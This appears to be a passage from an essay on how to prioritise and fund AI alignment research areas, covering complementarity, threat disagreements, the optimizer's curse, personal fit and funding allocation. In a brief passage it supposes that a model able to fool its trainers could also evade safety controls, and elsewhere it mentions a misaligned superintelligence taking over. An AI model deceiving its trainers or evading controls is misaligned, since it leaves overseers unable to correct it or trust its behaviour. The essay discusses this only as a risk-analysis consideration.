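| Gain from one more point on the 30% area | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Gain from one more point on the 60% area | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

When both areas must succeed, it is better to improve the weaker one, but when either is enough, it is better to improve the stronger one. This is because a gain in one area then matters only if the other fails, and the weaker area fails more often. Progress in one area also makes improving the other more useful when both are necessary, and less useful when either is enough. If the 60% area improved to 90%, a one-point gain in the other would add 0.9 points to the overall chance of success instead of 0.6 when both are necessary, but only 0.1 instead of 0.4 when either is enough.

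The 72% figure relies on the strong assumption that training and control fail independently. A model that can fool its trainers may also be good at evading safeguards. If so, training and control would often fail together, and 72% would be too optimistic.

Few real pairs fit either pattern exactly. The first example treats a flawed target as worthless, but an AI with a flawed target might still do half as much good as one with a sound target. A point on the method would then be worth about five times as much as a point on the target. Alternatively, an AI that successfully pursued a flawed target might do as much harm as a good target would do good, the kind of result that worries Cederborg and Chi. In that case, a point on the target would be worth three times as much as a point on the method. The comparison can therefore depend mainly on how much good or harm an AI does when it successfully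 pursues a flawed target, and counts of researchers provide no evidence about that.

Funders can ask applicants which other work has to succeed before theirs becomes useful, and how likely that work is to succeed. Where two areas depend on each other, it makes sense to consider their grants together and to compare the areas again after a breakthrough in either.

### Disagreement about the threat

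Alignment theory had 12 FTEs on the 2025 staff list and multi-agent safety had 11, so headcount hardly distinguishes them. Suppose two evaluators accept those numbers and consider both areas equally tractable. The first sees a 40% chance that a misaligned superintelligence takes over, and a 5% chance that conflict among AI systems that each obey their owners causes a catastrophe. The second puts these chances at 5% and 20%. If theory helps only with the first danger and multi-agent work only with the second, the value of the next researcher in each area is proportional to the risk that area addresses divided by its headcount. The first evaluator would therefore add a researcher to theory, and the second would add one to multi-agent safety.

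| | Alignment theory | Multi-agent safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 40 ÷ 12 = 3.3 | 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45 | Theory better by about 7 times |
| Second evaluator | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 | 20 ÷ 11 = 1.8 | Multi-agent safety better by about 4 times |

A better headcount would not bring these two any closer. They would have to argue about how AI is likely to develop.

Some funders choose grants mainly by the threat they expect. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* starts from the view that present trends lead by default to unaligned superintelligence, which would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if alignment theory stays near its current level. Its author therefore funds only work that might delay or avert this outcome, such as ambitious technical research that might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. A project to stop ordinary AI agents from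 fixing prices would probably not qualify, no matter how few people worked on it.

People who agree that a problem is important and difficult can still disagree about what to do. In late 2025, a philosopher who had moved into AI safety told Dai that the philosophical problems on his list were important and deserved more people. The philosopher had considered working on them but found them too hard to settle. Derek Parfit had spent decades on *On What Matters*, an attempt to resolve the main questions of ethics, and had convinced few of his colleagues. The philosopher preferred to leave the problems to corrigible AI assistants, which could set out every view, objection and reply much faster than people can.

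Dai accepted that many of the problems were very hard, but saw this as another reason to pause AI development. He pointed out that the number of possible replies to replies grows exponentially, and that philosophers who have read the same arguments still judge them differently. The disagreement is largely about what kind of AI companies will build and how people will use it, so it would remain even if both sides agreed on how many philosophers work on alignment.

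A funder who can't decide between worldviews might average their estimates. With equal weights, theory gets 1.9 in the example and multi-agent safety gets 1.1, mainly because the first evaluator expects a larger disaster. Averaging generally gives a lot of influence to whoever makes the most extreme claim. If someone argues that an area is 100,000 times better than the alternatives, and a funder gives the argument a 1% chance of being right, the area still looks about 1,000 times better.

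Karnofsky has defended what he calls cluster thinking, which limits this influence. The decision-maker draws a recommendation from each of several perspectives and weighs the recommendations, instead of putting every consideration into one formula. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky notes in support that successful forecasters combine several models. In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post about errors in rankings, one reader replied that forecasters combine predictions, whereas cluster thinking combines recommendations. A funder who combined the predictions and then chose the highest expected value would still choose the option favoured by the extreme model. The reader is right that forecasting records don't justify cluster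 thinking, so a funder who adopts it is making a separate judgement about how far to trust extreme claims.

Another option is worldview diversification, in which a funder divides its budget among several plausible worldviews and spends each share on the work that looks best under that worldview. This wastes some money if one worldview is correct, but it avoids spending everything on the wrong one. A funder can also look for work that is useful under several worldviews. An area that scored 2.5 with the first evaluator and 1.5 with the second would rank second on both lists but have a higher average, 2.0, than either theory or multi-agent safety.

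### Errors in the scores

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the trouble with choosing the highest score. There are ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine range from 36 to 60 and can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so anyone who picks the one labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

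Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. An option can score high because it is good or because of a lucky error, and choosing the top score selects for both. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, the errors have a standard deviation of one, and the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 options it is about 2, so a survey that ranks 76 research areas is even more prone to this error.

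The curse weakens as the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives new results for three options whose true values are equally spaced. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is 0.54 too high on average. The original paper had put this excess at 0.22. When they are three standard deviations apart, the choice is right 98% of the time and the excess is 0.07. One reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* thought the curse a minor problem because causes differ so much in impact. That argument works if the errors are small compared with the differences, but nobody has measured either in alignment research.

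If every score is equally unreliable, the top area is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than its score suggests. The ranking becomes unreliable when some scores contain more error than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors for the speculative projects were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate.

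Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score towards a common average, with less reliable scores moving further:

adjusted score = weight × score + (1 − weight) × average

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The area nearest the middle of the ranking had a promise score of 14, which can serve as the average. Suppose that the areas' true scores have a spread of 3, that one person's rating has an error of about 6, and that raters err independently. The weight is then n/(n + 4), where n is the number of raters. The table applies it to the survey's top six areas, counting four raters for the first.

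| Area | Raters | Original score | Weight | Adjusted score | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 4 | 21.25 | 0.50 | 17.6 | 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 | 20.22 | 0.43 | 16.7 | 5 |
| Evaluating deception and related behaviour | 4 | 20.19 | 0.50 | 17.1 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 0.69 | 17.9 | 1 |
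| Cyber evaluations | 4 | 19.13 | 0.50 | 16.6 | 6 |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 0.80 | 17.7 | 2 |

Monitoring AI agents moves from fourth to first and detecting latent capabilities from sixth to second, because more people rated them. The gap between the best and worst of the six nearly halves, from 2.7 points to 1.4. Different assumptions about the errors would change the order again, so the safest conclusion is that the survey doesn't separate these six areas very well.

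The adjustment also raises low scores. The lowest-ranked area in the survey, on how the training process searches for a solution, scored 4.67 with three raters and 10 after adjustment. Neglected areas tend to have few raters, so their extreme scores, high or low, are weak evidence about how promising they are.

Supporters of speculative research can reasonably reply that the weight given to a score depends on the ratio between the spread of errors and the spread of true values, so large errors matter less if the true values also vary widely. If some philosophical projects are worthless and others enormously valuable, a very high score for one of them could deserve as much trust as a moderately high score for an evaluation project. Supporters can also dispute the choice of average. Someone who thinks philosophical projects are better than most alignment work will want to adjust those projects'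 scores towards a higher average.

In practice, funders can't observe the true values or the errors. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a method of this kind reduced bias in tests at Meta. But a company that runs many similar experiments has plenty of data to estimate how much its results vary, while alignment funders have few comparable results. Related areas also share errors, for example if the same four specialists rated all of them. Shared errors weaken the winner's curse, so a funder who treats the errors as independent will correct too much.

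GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the claim that they raise incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. It makes no separate adjustment for the optimizer's curse and instead relies on close scrutiny of its leading programmes. titotal isn't fully convinced by this approach, because GiveWell would still treat two estimates as equally valid if one remained far more uncertain after the same scrutiny. Berger commented on the post that the curse is probably an issue for Coefficient Giving too, and is one of many reasons he finds worldview diversification attractive.

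Funders of alignment research could get much of the benefit without any formula by asking new experts to rate the top ten areas. The new experts' errors would not have affected which areas made the top ten, so the selection would not inflate the new scores. These experts would have to rate the areas without seeing the first scores.

### Choosing for one person

A ranking for the average researcher may be wrong for a particular one. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published *How well does RL scale?*, one of a series of essays on what AI companies gain by using more computing power to train and run their models. Dai asked him why he considered this more valuable than solving philosophical problems in AI safety. To Dai, the essay looked like straightforward empirical research that many people could do, whereas very few professional philosophers worry about AI risk. Dai thought that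 if Ord hadn't written it, someone better suited to such work would have done so soon after.

Ord replied that he wasn't sure he was making the best use of his time. He split his research about equally between the scaling essays and more philosophical work, which he suspected was generally more important. But it was harder to tell whether the philosophy was on the right track, and fewer people wanted it. He also found himself "vastly more effective" when he had a way into a problem and a drive to write up the results, as he recently had with scaling. His post at Oxford required him to produce research that a reasonable number of people found useful.

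Dai and Ord were both talking about personal fit. Dai meant Ord's training, which is rare among people who worry about AI, and Ord meant how much he would get done. Suppose a typical philosopher would do three times as much good working on philosophical questions as on scaling. Someone who is typical at philosophy but produces four times as much as the typical philosopher on scaling should choose scaling, by 4 to 3. But if others would soon have done half of that scaling work anyway, philosophy is the better choice, by 3 to 2.

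Ord had some reason to doubt that others would have done the analysis. He was puzzled that nobody outside the AI companies had published the same results first. Another participant in the discussion had seen no one else in effective altruism attempt a similar analysis. Dai's argument is stronger for work that several teams are already racing to finish.

However, productivity is easy to misjudge. An essay on scaling can get a large response within days, while a philosophical paper may take years to find readers, so a researcher could mistake a quick response for a sign of importance. Ord suspected that demand doesn't match importance very well. Researchers who have a choice could spend a few months on each kind of work, as Ord's divided schedule allows, and ask people who might use the results to judge both.

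### Moving people and moving money

Whether an area needs people or money also affects who should choose it. *lukeprog's quick takes* describes a funder's search for right-of-centre policy groups that could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had produced only a few opportunities that seemed good enough. Someone able to start a good organisation could therefore add much more there than another donor would.

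The same may be true more widely. *Survey of AI safety*, which polled leaders in the field in 2026, concluded that talent, not funding, is now the binding constraint. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start. The areas where another dollar would do the most good could therefore be quite different from those where another experienced research leader would.

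Large funders face a further difficulty because their own grants change the ranking. Suppose one area receives $2 million a year and another $20 million, with logarithmic returns in both, and that importance multiplied by tractability is 1 for the smaller area and 2 for the larger. The value of the next million dollars is then that product divided by current spending.

| Funder's grants so far | Annual spending in the smaller area | Annual spending in the larger area | Value of the next $1 million in the smaller area | Value of the next $1 million in the larger area |
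|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $20 million | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $8 million | $10 million | $20 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $50 million | $24 million | $48 million | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At first, an extra dollar does five times as much good in the smaller area, so a funder with $1 million should give all of it there. Once the smaller area has received $8 million, an extra dollar does equal good in either area. From then on, the funder should give the larger area two dollars for every dollar it gives the smaller one, which keeps the value of an extra dollar equal in both. A funder with $50 million would give $22 million to the smaller area and $28 million to the larger, so most of the money would go to the area that looked worse at the start. The total benefit is 30% higher than if the smaller area had received all $50 million.

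The same reasoning works for any number of areas with diminishing returns. If the next million would do more good in one funded area than in another, moving a million from the second to the first increases the total good. Once the marginal values are equal, moving money no longer helps. An area whose first dollar would do less good than a marginal dollar in the funded areas should get nothing. An area below its minimum team size is an exception, because it needs either enough money to reach the minimum or none.

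In practice, the smaller area may be unable to spend a twelvefold increase in its budget well, as the funder in the example would require. A field with a handful of experienced researchers might have good projects for only $10 million. The other $12 million should then go to the larger area or wait until the smaller one has trained more people. A funder can also set different standards for different areas instead of giving each a fixed share. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy marked the areas it was most eager to fund and others for which it would set a high bar, so an exceptional project in a less favoured area still had a chance.

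Several small donors can overfund an area, just as one large funder can, if they all follow the same ranking. If ten donors each gave $5 million to the smaller area in the example, its budget would reach $52 million, more than twice what it should be. This will matter more if AI fortunes produce many new donors. Stan reports that Berger expects $40 billion a year for American philanthropy, which he compared to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Donors can avoid overfunding an area by telling each other what they plan to fund, or by giving through a common fund that tracks each area's total.

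A small donor may do best in areas where large funders give little. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* assessed a proposal for small grants to Timaeus, a research group that has since merged into Resolution, and judged that large institutional funding for the same researchers "heavily dilutes" what such grants can achieve. By contrast, *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $7,200 grant that Joel Becker made in October 2023 to support Robert Long's research on AI consciousness. Long had good connections at the leading AI companies and experiments almost ready to run, and mainly needed a desk and access to models. The post argues for small grants and highlights successes, so it is weak evidence about how well the average grant does. But it shows that a few thousand dollars can start work in an area that hardly anyone funds.
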